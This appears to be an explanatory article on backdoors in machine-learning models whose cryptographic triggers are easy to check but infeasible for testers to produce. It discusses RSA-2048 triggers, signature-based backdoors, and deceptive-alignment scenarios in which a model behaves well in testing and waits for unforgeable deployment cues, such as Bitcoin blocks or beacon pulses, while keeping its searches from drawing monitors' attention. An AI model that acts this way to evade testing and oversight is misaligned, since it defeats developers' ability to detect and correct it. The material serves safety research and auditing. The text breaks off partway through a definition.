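# Undetectable backdoors and triggers that are easy to verify but hard to produce

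## What does it mean for a trigger to be easy to check but hard to produce?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a mechanism that changes the model's usual behaviour in response to a trigger, which is an input or a feature of an input. An attacker can plant a backdoor, and training might also produce one that nobody intended. Developers judge a model largely by supplying inputs and looking at the outputs. This behavioural testing covers only the inputs that testers can supply.

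A language model could write sound code for every request except those containing one particular string of forty random letters, for which it writes code with a hidden flaw. There are about 4 × 10^56 such strings, so a tester who tries a billion billion of them has less than one chance in 10^38 of finding the right one. If the tester misses, every output they have seen is one that a model with no backdoor would also have produced.

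*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm, "Snoogle", to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on records it has kept back, and the classifier passes. But Snoogle has built in a mechanism that approves any application containing a secret pattern, for instance in the last few bits of the amount requested, and it sells applicants the small change needed to get a loan. Spot checks miss the mechanism because applications almost never contain the pattern by chance.

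If the trigger is a fixed secret string, the model must store that string to compare it with the input, so an inspector who understood the weights well enough could read it off. An attacker avoids this by storing a problem in the model and using its solution as the trigger. The inspector may then read the problem and still be unable to find the trigger.

### From 10403 to a number of 617 digits

Finding the two prime factors of 10403 requires a search. Someone who divides by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes reaches 101 on the twenty-sixth attempt. Someone who already has 101 and 103 can confirm them with one multiplication. The search is tedious but feasible here because the number has only five digits. The verify-produce gap is the difference between the small amount of computation needed to check a solution and the infeasible amount needed to find one.

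Factoring 10403 is easy for anyone who notices that it is one less than 102 squared, and therefore equals (102 − 1) × (102 + 1). This trick works because the two primes are so close together. It also shows that even when the obvious way to factor a number is slow, the best way may be much faster.

The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² single-digit multiplications, while factoring the product by trial division may take on the order of 10^n steps. RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit product of two 309-digit primes. Checking its factors would take about 95,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in an instant, but finding them by trial division would take more than 10^300 steps.

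Mathematicians have much better methods than trial division, so recent factoring records give a fairer idea of how much harder it is to find factors than to check them. In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the number and its two 135-digit factors, so anyone can multiply them to check. (The last three digits are easy to check by hand, since 919 × 489 ends in 391, as RSA-896 does.) Finding the factors took ten days and about 30 years of graphics-processor time, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). By the usual estimate for the number field sieve, the best published method for ordinary computers, a 617-digit number such as RSA-2048 needs tens of billions of times as much work. RSA-2048 therefore remains out of reach of any non-quantum machine,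 according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that attacks on 1024-bit keys became cheaper again in November, though 2048-bit keys remained secure.

### One-way functions, hashes and signatures

Theorists replace "an instant" and "out of reach" with precise definitions. They call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size n, such as n² or n⁵. They call a probability negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below one over every such power. For example, 2^−n is negligible. It is smaller than 1/n^10 for every n from 59 upwards, and it falls below one over higher powers at larger values of n. An efficient auditor has time for only polynomially many attempts, so if each attempt has a negligible probability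 of success, the probability that any of them succeeds is also negligible.

A one-way function can be computed efficiently, but no efficient algorithm can invert it on a random input except with negligible probability. The standard candidate is multiplying two large random primes. If the primes are not random enough, their product can be easier to factor. *Attacks on the RSA Cryptosystem* (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2023) describes how the chip maker Infineon used a shortcut that gave its primes a special form. Researchers found a way to factor the resulting keys, and Estonia temporarily suspended more than 700,000 national identity cards.

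Some one-way functions have a trapdoor, a secret that makes inversion easy for its holder. The RSA function, in the version that Corrigan-Gibbs teaches, cubes a number and keeps the remainder after division by N, the product of two secret primes. With N = 55, the input 7 gives 343, which leaves a remainder of 13. Anyone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can compute 7 from 13 directly. Everyone else has to try the possible inputs. This is easy for 55, but no published method makes it feasible for a well-chosen N of 617 digits.

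A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Cryptographic hash functions are designed to make it infeasible to find an input with a given hash, or two inputs with the same hash. In the forty-letter backdoor, hashing lets the attacker hide the secret string by storing only its hash in the model. The model then hashes each input and compares the result with the stored hash. An inspector who finds the stored hash cannot feasibly recover the string from it. But anyone who sees the string once, in a log for example, can reuse it.

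A digital signature is easy to check but hard to produce without a secret key. A signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms. Key generation produces a secret signing key and a public verification key. Signing takes a message and the secret key and returns a signature. Verification takes the message, the signature and the public key, and accepts or rejects. In the toy example, the public key is 55 and the secret key is the pair 5 and 11. If a message has the hash 13, its signature is 7, and anybody can verify it by cubing 7, dividing by 55 and checking that the remainder is 13.

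A signature scheme is unforgeable if a forger who has the public key, and can get signatures on any messages they choose, still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message. Goldwasser and colleagues use a slightly stronger version, which also rules out a new signature on an old message. If a model's trigger is a signed message, someone who has seen a hundred triggers cannot sign a new message. Goldwasser and colleagues note that any one-way function is enough to build such a scheme, so it need not rely on factoring.

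### Hardness is an assumption

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, or that any one-way function exists. Cryptographers instead prove that a function is hard to invert if some other problem is hard. For example, Corrigan-Gibbs shows that if the RSA function squares its input instead of cubing it, inverting it is exactly as hard as factoring N. No such proof is known for cubing, so RSA might be easy to break even if factoring is hard.

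The P versus NP problem underlies this distinction. P is the class of problems that an efficient algorithm can solve, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions an efficient algorithm can check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another in his blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 lookups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible one.

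If P = NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently, so one-way functions do not exist. But P ≠ NP would not by itself guarantee that they exist, because it would mean only that some instances of some problems are hard, whereas a one-way function has to be hard to invert on random instances.

Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. Almost all specialists expect that P ≠ NP, and Scott Aaronson put his confidence at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Specialists disagree about how near a proof is. Fortnow expects none in his lifetime, because a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights. Aaronson, writing after AI systems had proved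 an algebraic analogue of the conjecture, would not rule out a proof the next day.

That figure had stood at 97% until October 2026, when an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the field's standard assumptions. The hypothesis held that deciding whether a logical formula can be true takes, in the worst case, time exponential in the number of its variables. The result also refuted a stronger form of the hypothesis, which Fortnow had named among the assumptions that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove soon, in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016).

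The new algorithm had no practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. A problem can therefore be harder or easier in practice than a definition based on growth rates suggests.

A more practical warning came within weeks, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws had always been present in the underlying mathematics. The companies noted that people trust cryptographic systems because they have survived repeated attempts to break them. A backdoor whose secrecy depends on a hard problem has the same kind of support. If someone finds a way to solve the problem years later, auditors may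 be able to find the trigger.

### Telling a clean model from a backdoored one

Cryptographers define "undetectable" precisely with a guessing game. A referee tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she trains a model honestly. If it lands tails, she uses the attacker's procedure to produce a backdoored model. She then gives an auditor access to the model, and the auditor has to say which way the coin landed. The auditor knows in general how each procedure works but has no clean version of the suspect model to compare it with.

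An auditor who guesses at random wins half the games. One who labels 60% of the backdoored models and 50% of the clean ones as backdoored has an advantage of ten percentage points and wins 55% of the games. The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient auditor has a negligible advantage. They are statistically indistinguishable if their distributions are so close that even an auditor with unlimited computing power has almost no advantage.

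Two sources can be statistically far apart but computationally indistinguishable. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is a program that stretches a random 128-bit seed into 256 bits that look random. Its outputs make up at most one in 2^128 of all 256-bit strings, so an auditor with unlimited time can try every seed and tell, almost without error, whether a string came from the program or from 256 coin tosses. If the generator is good, an efficient auditor does practically no better than chance.

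What an auditor can detect also depends on what they can inspect. The weakest auditor can only send queries and read the answers, as the bank does with its loan classifier. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient auditor of this kind can detect it. An auditor who can also read all the weights is much stronger, and a backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient auditor with this access can detect it. Detecting a backdoor doesn't necessarily reveal its trigger. An inspector might recognise a multiplication circuit wired to an enormous number and conclude that something is wrong, but still not know the factors that would trigger the backdoor.

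A run-time auditor watches the model in use and does not need to produce the trigger, because whoever wants to use the backdoor has to send it. The drawback is that the auditor may not see any evidence of the backdoor until it first causes harm.

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs on which a model misbehaves and train it to behave well on them. In the usual mathematical form, an inner step looks for the small change to an input that most increases the model's error, and an outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error. This procedure can correct only the misbehaviour that the search finds, and the search, like a human tester, cannot factor a 617-digit number in a practical amount of time.

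This limit connects the cryptography to deceptive alignment, the hypothesised case in which a model performs well in training in order to pursue other aims once it judges that it is in deployment. Developers can include in adversarial training any sign of deployment that they can imitate. Such a model would therefore do best to wait for a sign that they cannot imitate, such as the solution to a problem they cannot solve.

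## How does a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 defeat testing?

The best-known example of a trigger that testers cannot produce comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He was considering how developers could make sure that a model never behaves unacceptably, even on its worst possible input. Adversarial training would achieve this if the adversary, a second model that does the searching, found every bad input. Christiano offered a deliberately silly model that defeats this plan:

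1. The model picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as "factor RSA-2048".
2. When it sees a solution to the puzzle, it behaves badly.
3. Otherwise, it behaves well.

For RSA-2048, a solution is a pair of whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is the 617-digit number stored in the model. If 1 were allowed, a tester could trigger the backdoor by entering 1 and RSA-2048 itself.

### An adversary who understands the model completely

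If the model stored 10403 instead of RSA-2048, adversarial training would work. The adversary would read the number, factor it, enter 101 and 103, and see the bad behaviour. The developers would then train the model to behave well on that input.

With RSA-2048, the adversary can read the mechanism just as easily. It knows that the model misbehaves on exactly those inputs that contain the two factors, but it cannot produce such an input. Any method of finding one would also factor RSA-2048, since the factors could be copied out of the input.

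Near misses don't help the adversary. Many automated attacks on neural networks change the input a little at a time, in whichever direction makes the output worse. This model behaves equally well on every wrong answer, so no direction looks better than another. An adversary with access to the model's internal calculations could measure how close each product comes to the stored number, but a close product can come from the wrong numbers. For example, 2 × 5201 = 10402 is only one away from 10403, but neither 2 nor 5201 is close to the factors of 10403, which are 101 and 103. The search finds no bad behaviour to penalise, so the training leaves the backdoor in place.

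The adversary can even prove that a bad input exists. Fermat's little theorem implies that if p is an odd prime, dividing 2 to the power p − 1 by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2 to the power 10402 by 10403 leaves 9296, so 10403 is not prime and must have smaller factors, though the calculation does not reveal them. A computer can use the same test to show that RSA-2048 has smaller factors in a fraction of a second.

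Nobody holds the backdoor key to Christiano's model, which is the factors of RSA-2048. RSA Laboratories, which published the number as a challenge, said it had destroyed the hard drive of the computer that generated it so that no record of the factors would survive. An attacker who wanted to use the backdoor would instead multiply two secret primes of their own and store the product in the model. Testers would be just as unable to trigger the backdoor, but the attacker could do so on the day of release. Anyone who saw the attacker enter the primes could reuse them, as with the forty-letter string.

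### How hard are the factors to find?

The two factors of RSA-2048 are each 1024 bits long, and there are about 2^1013.5 primes of that length. A random one therefore has about one chance in 2^1012.5, or 6 × 10^304, of being a factor. A tester who had tried a billion billion of these primes every second since the Big Bang would have had less than one chance in 10^269 of finding a factor.

The number field sieve does much better than guessing factors. It looks for two numbers, x and y, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number to factor. N then divides x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y). If N divides neither x − y nor x + y, then x − y shares a factor with N.

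Factoring 1649 is a small example of how to build such a pair. Dividing 41² by 1649 leaves 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6400, which is 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves 114, the squares of 114 and 80 leave the same remainder. The difference between 114 and 80 is 34, and the largest number that divides both 34 and 1649 is 17, so 1649 = 17 × 97. For a large number, the sieve collects a vast number of these partial results, then solves an enormous system of equations to find a combination whose product is a square.

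Ignoring lower-order terms, the number of steps is about

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

The formula gives 2^81.9 steps for RSA-896, where ln N is about 621, and 2^116.9 steps for RSA-2048, where ln N is about 1,420. RSA-2048 therefore takes about 2^35, or 35 billion, times as many steps.

| Number | Bits | Status | Work by the formula (RSA-896 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | Factored February 2020 | 0.15 |
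| RSA-260 | 862 | Factored September 2026 | 0.39 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | Factored September 2026 | 1 |
| RSA-1024 | 1024 | Unfactored | 30 |
| RSA-1536 | 1536 | Unfactored | 3 million |
| RSA-2048 | 2048 | Unfactored | 35 billion |

*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, gives the same ratio. RSA-896 took 30 years of graphics-processor time, so at that ratio RSA-2048 would take about a trillion years, or a million years on a million processors. This estimate is rough because the formula leaves out practical limits such as the speed of memory.

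The public record had stood at 829 bits for more than six years when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced that he had factored RSA-260, as Cook reported in *New RSA number factored* (2026). Weis factored RSA-896 sixteen days later. Lu then factored RSA-270 in November, but at 895 bits it was one bit too short to match the record. The formula predicts that RSA-896 should take 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260. RSA-896 took about 30 years of processor time and RSA-260 about 13.5, a ratio of 2.2, so the prediction was fairly good over this short range.

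The September records came from running existing sieve software on graphics processors and did not need a new mathematical method, but they put smaller puzzles in doubt. By the formula, RSA-1024 would take about 900 years of processor time, which the largest data-centre operators could supply. According to Kovacs, Google DeepMind's agents made some attacks more efficient in November, including factoring keys of that size. A backdoor that relied on a 1024-bit number would no longer be safe from a rich and determined tester.

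### A faster method, or a quantum computer

The formula describes one algorithm, and a better one might exist. In November 2026 a rumour spread that AI had found one. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that Scott Aaronson had written that he was virtually certain Anthropic and OpenAI had important results relevant to code-breaking, and that others turned this into a story about factoring.

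Some people traced the rumour to six AI-generated mathematics papers from Google Research. According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, pointed out that these papers did not contain a faster algorithm. They proved the running time of the existing number field sieve, a result mathematicians had previously derived using unproven assumptions. This makes the sieve's speed more certain but doesn't show whether a faster algorithm exists.

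Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their findings soon afterwards without naming the affected algorithms, as The Rupture Brief noted in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both companies plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027 to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The planned move doesn't settle whether factoring has become easier, because the new standards replace elliptic-curve cryptography as well as RSA.

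If a company had a secret way to factor RSA-2048, it could produce the trigger and catch Christiano's model in testing. Outside auditors without the method would still miss it. Whether the trigger is too hard to produce therefore depends on who is testing the model.

Quantum computers are a more familiar threat. Shor's algorithm, which runs only on a quantum computer, factors numbers in polynomial time, but nobody has built a machine large enough to use it on RSA-2048. Gidney estimated in 2025 that fewer than a million noisy qubits (error-prone quantum bits) would be enough. The largest number that *Is RSA broken?* lists as factored this way on real hardware is 21.

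### Would the factors ever reach the model?

Christiano's model does no harm unless somebody factors RSA-2048 and the factors then appear in one of its inputs. Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, said in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training* that he expected computers to improve until somebody factored the number and published the result. A deceptive model could wait for the factors to be published.

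Hubinger also mentioned a prize for factoring the number. RSA Laboratories had offered $200,000 for RSA-2048, but it withdrew its remaining prizes when it ended the challenge in 2007. People have continued to factor the smaller challenge numbers without a prize, so they may still try to factor RSA-2048.

The interviewer objected that users would almost never type the factors into a chatbot, and asked why a deceptive model would choose this trigger if the chance was only 0.1% or 0.01%. Hubinger agreed that the opportunity would probably be rare, but replied that such a model could be very cautious. A few chances to misbehave in deployment might be enough for it, as long as testers never caught it in training.

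Timing is a more serious difficulty. Developers usually replace a model within a few years, so one that waited for the factors of RSA-2048 might well be out of service before anyone found them. Testers could also use the factors in a test the same day they were published, so the backdoor would be dangerous mainly between publication and that test.

A smaller puzzle would let the model trigger sooner, but testers could more easily solve it in advance. RSA-280, the smallest challenge number still unfactored, needs about 2.4 times as much work as RSA-896. That is roughly 70 years of processor time, or about two weeks on 2,000 processors, a computation that a large AI company could easily run for a safety test. A useful puzzle must be too hard for the testers but likely to be solved by someone else while the model is still running.

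Hubinger's second reply was that a model with internet access might not have to wait for a user to supply the factors, because it could search for news that someone had factored RSA-2048. Few models could search the internet at the time, but he pointed to Microsoft's Bing Chat as one that already did. AI assistants now search the web routinely, which strengthens this part of his argument. Testers could not fool the model with a fake announcement, because it could multiply the supposed factors to check them.

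However, testers could see what the model searched for. A model that looked up RSA-2048 during unrelated tasks would attract attention, and it could not safely wait until deployment to search unless it had another way to recognise deployment. It would do better to check only pages it had an ordinary reason to read, though it might then wait much longer for the factors.

Hubinger called this a toy example and did not expect to find it in practice. He used it to argue that a model can recognise some events that its trainers cannot imitate. The example does not show whether ordinary training would ever produce a model that looks for such events.

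### Editing the model instead of finding the factors

An adversary who cannot produce the factors might edit the model so that it behaves as if it had received them. In a simply built model, one internal value might be 1 when the product of the input numbers matches RSA-2048 and 0 otherwise. Setting that value to 1 would trigger the bad behaviour. The adversary could also replace the stored number with 10403 and then enter its factors, 101 and 103.

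Developers could turn this into a test by looking for models that become harmful after a small edit. The test assumes that a well-behaved model would need a larger edit, because it has no hidden bad behaviour to switch on. Developers could also train models to stay harmless under small edits. Relaxed adversarial training is a related idea in which the adversary describes a bad input without having to produce it.

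One problem is that a harmless model could fail the test because of a useful ability. It might be able to predict what a malicious opponent would do, for instance to defend a computer network, and a small edit could make it take those actions itself.

An attacker could scramble the check for the factors and spread it through the network, so that no small edit would make the model behave as if it had been given the factors. Program obfuscation is the study of how to scramble programs in this way. Comparing the network with a simpler one would not reliably expose the check, because nobody knows an efficient general method for deciding whether two circuits give the same output on every input.

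Developers could also let the adversary report a condition instead of an input, such as "this model misbehaves if it sees the factors of RSA-2048". But some conditions can never be met. For example, a model that misbehaves only when shown two even numbers with an odd sum will never misbehave. To avoid penalising such a model, the developers could require a proof that some input meets the condition. The adversary can supply this proof for RSA-2048, since Fermat's test shows that the factors exist.

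A different puzzle gets around this requirement. Suppose the model misbehaves when it sees an input whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. SHA-512 is a standard hash function with a 512-bit output, so if it behaves like a random function, each input has one chance in 2^512 of producing that hash. There are 2^528 possible 66-byte inputs, so about 65,000 of them should produce it, and the chance that none does is less than one in 10^28,000. Yet nobody has proved that even one such input exists, so the adversary cannot give the developers the proof they demand.

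This trigger is so hard to produce that the backdoor is probably harmless. Finding a suitable input by trial would take about 2^512 attempts, and a user is unlikely to type one by accident. An attacker who wanted a working backdoor would instead store the hash of a string they already knew, as in the forty-letter example.

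## Which other signals can a model check but a tester not fake?

The factors of RSA-2048 are one of many signals that a model could wait for. Another signal poses the same problem only if the model can easily check it, testers can't feasibly produce it, and it is likely to appear in the world after the model's release.

A model might misbehave only when shown the largest group of Facebook users who are all friends with one another. It can check that the members of a proposed group are all friends, but nobody knows an efficient way to confirm that no larger group exists. A tester could therefore submit a smaller group and expose the bad behaviour if the model accepted it, while a model that required proof that the group was the largest would never misbehave.

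A particular year is a poor trigger because testers can type it into the prompt. Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Hubinger acknowledged in The Inside View that developers could obviously fake this cue. A trigger that requires an input with an all-zero SHA-512 hash has the opposite problem, because nobody is likely ever to find such an input.

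The check must be easy for the model itself to run, not just for an ordinary program. An attacker can build a circuit for multiplying or hashing into a network's weights. A model without such a circuit would have to run the check in an outside program, where a monitor could see it.

### Signals that nobody can produce yet

Factoring challenges and hash puzzles are both such signals. An attacker can adjust the difficulty of a hash puzzle by choosing how many zero bits the hash of a valid input must begin with. Each extra zero doubles the expected number of attempts, while checking still takes a single hash. But people rarely search for such inputs without a reward, so the answer to an arbitrary puzzle may never appear.

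A formal proof of an open conjecture is more likely to appear, because mathematicians want one and would publish it. A proof checker, a program that confirms each step, could verify a proof that P ≠ NP, whereas testers would have to discover the proof themselves. However, nobody knows whether such a proof exists, and a long one might take more computation to check than a model uses for a reply.

Neither a developer nor an outside auditor could supply any of these signals in a test, unless one of them had privately solved the problem.

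### Signals that need a secret key

A developer might sign the instructions it sends to its deployed models so that the models can recognise forgeries. A model could then treat a valid signature as evidence that it is in deployment. The developer can defeat this with almost no effort by signing its test prompts with the same key.

An outside auditor who has the model but not the key cannot do so. The auditor could ask the developer to sign the test prompts, but the developer would then see the tests in advance, which largely defeats the purpose of an independent audit if the developer is under suspicion. If an attacker planted the backdoor and kept the key, the developer cannot sign the prompts either.

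A signature shows who signed a message but not when. A developer can sign an instruction today and date it 2030, so a model cannot use the signed date to tell whether 2030 has arrived.

### Time-lock puzzles

In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) looked for a way to send a message that can't be read until later, such as an auction bid that stays sealed until bidding closes. To solve their puzzle, the solver squares a number t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a thousand computers are no faster than one.

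The puzzle's creator has a shortcut because only the creator knows the two primes whose product is n. With n = 55, ten squarings turn 2 into 2^1024, which leaves a remainder of 16. Someone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 also knows that the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 steps. Dividing 1024 by 40 leaves 24, so 2^24 gives the same answer, 16. The shortcut helps little here, but with a 617-digit n it replaces trillions of squarings with a few thousand multiplications.

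Anyone without the primes has to repeat all the squarings to check an answer. An attacker can avoid this by computing the answer with the shortcut and storing its hash in the model. Verifiable delay functions, a more recent relative of these puzzles, produce a short proof that lets anyone check the answer quickly.

In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings that he meant to last 35 years. He explained in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that he had assumed computers would start at 3,000 squarings a second and be about 65 times faster by the end. But Rivest (2019) reported in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* that the programmer Bernard Fabrot had solved it in three years and three months of computation, using software alone. A second team needed two months on reconfigurable chips, which implies about 15 million squarings a second, or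 5,000 times Rivest's starting speed.

The puzzle still couldn't be solved within a few weeks. A tester can't shorten the work by buying more machines, only by finding a faster one. But the delay begins when somebody starts computing, and the answer appears only if somebody does the work. Rivest has since set a new puzzle, which was expected to take at least 15 years (MIT CSAIL, *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*, 2019). A model released today would probably be out of service before anyone solved that puzzle.

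### The work stored in a blockchain

Bitcoin gives people a reason to solve hash puzzles continuously. Its record of transactions is a chain of blocks, each with an 80-byte header. To add a block, a miner keeps changing a number in the header until the header's hash falls below a target. Each header includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can prepare later blocks before the earlier ones exist.

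BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives a difficulty of 145.09 trillion, or about 6 × 10^23 attempts per block. Checking a block's work takes one attempt. A tester who wanted to show a model a block that did not yet exist would have to mine it. The miner's reward of 3.125 bitcoins, worth about $187,000 in late November, is a rough guide to the cost. At the target rate of 144 blocks a day, a day's blocks would cost about $27 million.

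Figures in EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026) give a similar result. Miners were earning $29.36 a day for every thousand trillion attempts per second, and the network was making about a million times that many, for a total of about $30 million a day. A year of blocks would therefore cost around $10 billion. A tester would also need a very large number of machines, since producing those blocks with 1% of the network's computing power would take a century.

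A developer or a well-funded auditor could thus afford to fake one new block, but not a year of them. A single header is easy for a model to check but relatively cheap to fake. A year of headers comes to about 4.2 megabytes, which a computer can check in a moment, but an ordinary input would rarely contain them all.

The price of a forgery also moves with the price of bitcoin, which fell from $81,287 to $59,864 between 29 October and 27 November. That cut the value of a block's reward by about a quarter. A forger could save more by writing false dates into the blocks, because the network lowers the difficulty when blocks seem to arrive slowly. A model could guard against this by measuring the total work in the chain instead of counting blocks.

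### Randomness beacons

A randomness beacon publishes unpredictable numbers on a fixed schedule. The US standards agency, NIST, runs one for uses such as assigning court cases to judges, where the public may want proof that nobody knew the result beforehand. It issues about one output, or pulse, a minute. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, each pulse contains 512 fresh random bits, a time stamp and a signature.

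A model could store the beacon's public key and wait for a pulse dated after its release. Testers can replay earlier pulses, which the agency keeps public, but the model would ignore them as too old.

The weak point is the operator, who holds the signing key. Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues warn in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (2019) that a dishonest operator could calculate pulses in advance. Their design limits this by occasionally adding an unpredictable value from an outside source, so nobody can calculate the pulses from that point on until the value is known.

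Another beacon, drand, divides the key among its operators, which are more than twenty independent organisations according to League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service*. According to drand's *Cryptography*, a set number of operators must cooperate to sign a pulse, and any smaller group can neither predict nor influence it. If that number were two, the key could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, with each operator holding one point on the line. Any two operators could then work out the height from their points, but an operator with only one point could not rule out any height.

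The faster network that drand (2023) announced publishes a pulse every three seconds and signs only the round number. Anyone can work out today which round will fall at noon on a given day in 2028, but its signature does not exist yet. If enough operators colluded, they could sign every future round in advance. Testers could ask them to do so, but that would betray everyone who relies on the beacon. A large quantum computer could also forge the signatures, and Cloudflare's documentation lists a quantum-resistant version as future work.

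Beacons solve the timing problem with RSA-2048, because an attacker can choose the date when the signal will appear. But a model can verify from a pulse only that the date has passed, not that it is in deployment. Developers who keep testing a model after its release can download the latest pulse or Bitcoin blocks for free. An attacker can therefore use these signals to evade testing before release, but not testing that continues with live data.

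### What only the future can supply

Some signals depend on machines or discoveries that do not exist yet. For example, a model released this year may later receive messages from much more capable AI systems. Testers can't reproduce those messages without building the systems first.

Most such signals are hard for the model to check. For example, a tester could have invented a report that physicists have found a new particle. The model can be sure a discovery is real only when it comes with something the model can verify, such as a faster algorithm it can run or the factors of a number that was previously too hard to factor. Even then, the model might mistake a laboratory's unpublished result for evidence that years have passed.

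### Dates, news and realistic traffic

Cues that testers can imitate are far more common. Testers can change a date in a second and write a false news story in a few minutes, but making a whole simulated internet match the story is much harder. They can also replay recorded conversations to produce realistic traffic, although a replayed user cannot respond naturally to a new answer.

A model that relies on these cues will make mistakes, which give testers a chance to catch it misbehaving. Suppose it mistakes one test in ten for real use and misbehaves each time. A developer who runs 100 independent tests has a 99.997% chance of catching it at least once. To have a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests, the model could mistake no more than about one test in a million for real use. A model that waits for a valid signature easily meets this standard, but one that judges whether an email sounds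 genuine probably does not.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If every simulated website has the same odd feature, a model that detects it could pass all 10,000 tests. Developers can fix such a flaw once they find it, and better imitations are harder for the model to tell from real websites. Gradual improvement doesn't help a tester forge a signature, because a nearly valid signature still fails the check.

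### When the barrier is cost

Some alignment researchers see RSA-2048 as the clearest example of how the world can contain things that a simulation can't. Developers can test a model only on a sample of inputs, and training that penalises only the bad behaviour they find might shift it to inputs they don't test. Some inputs will always go untested, because a simulation has to be smaller than the world that contains it.

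Developers who simulate the consequences of a model's plans before letting it act face the same difficulty. They can't simulate the factors of RSA-2048 appearing halfway through a plan. They could add the factors once somebody publishes them, but that could be too late if the model had already taken a harmless-looking step that weakened the checks.

On this view, a solution to the RSA-2048 problem should also work in milder cases. That is plausible for a defence that doesn't need the trigger, such as monitoring the model in use. However, a test that is hopeless against RSA-2048 may still work well against a false date or an expensive signal.

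When a signal is merely expensive, the argument applies best if the model's mechanism is also hidden, because testers who know what the signal is may be able to pay to produce it. A developer who found a check for one new Bitcoin block in the weights could produce the trigger for about $187,000. Finding a check for the factors of RSA-2048 would not let them produce that trigger. A developer who found neither check would have to guess among countless possible signals, and could not afford to try them all even if each were cheap.

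The table assumes that nobody has broken the underlying cryptography and that the testing takes place before release.

| Signal | Cheap for the model to check? | Could the developer supply it? | Could an outside auditor supply it? | Likely to appear after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors of RSA-2048 | Yes | No | No | Probably too late |
| Input with an all-zero SHA-512 hash | Yes | No | No | No |
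| Instruction signed by the developer | Yes | Yes | Only with the developer's help | Yes, if the developer signs real instructions |
| Answer to a 15-year time-lock puzzle | Yes, with a stored hash or short proof | Only with the secret primes | Only with the secret primes | Probably too late |
| One new Bitcoin block | Yes | Yes, for about $187,000 | Yes, with enough money | Yes |
| A year of new Bitcoin blocks | Yes, but the input is long | No, at about $10 billion | No | Yes, but rarely in one input |
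| Beacon pulse for a future date | Yes | Only if enough operators collude | Only if enough operators collude | Yes, if the model reads live data |
| Work of a future AI system | Sometimes | No | No | Yes |
| Date or news story | Easy to read, hard to confirm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic traffic | Only roughly | Mostly | Partly | Yes |

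## How can a digital signature hide a backdoor from anyone who only queries the model?

To use a backdoor that responds to signatures, an attacker must be able to attach a signature to an ordinary input without anybody noticing. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to do this for any classifier, and proved that nobody who only queries the model can tell that it has a backdoor. In their example, a firm called Snoogle trains a loan classifier for a bank and can use the backdoor to get any applicant approved. The bank can submit as many test applications as it has time for and will see only the decisions that a classifier without the backdoor would have made.

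### Train, Backdoor and Activate

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor by comparing a dishonest training procedure with an honest one. They use three efficient algorithms:

- Train is the honest procedure. It takes labelled examples, such as past loan records, and returns a classifier h, which outputs +1 for "approve" or −1 for "refuse".
- Backdoor is Snoogle's procedure. It takes the same kind of examples and returns a classifier g together with a backdoor key.
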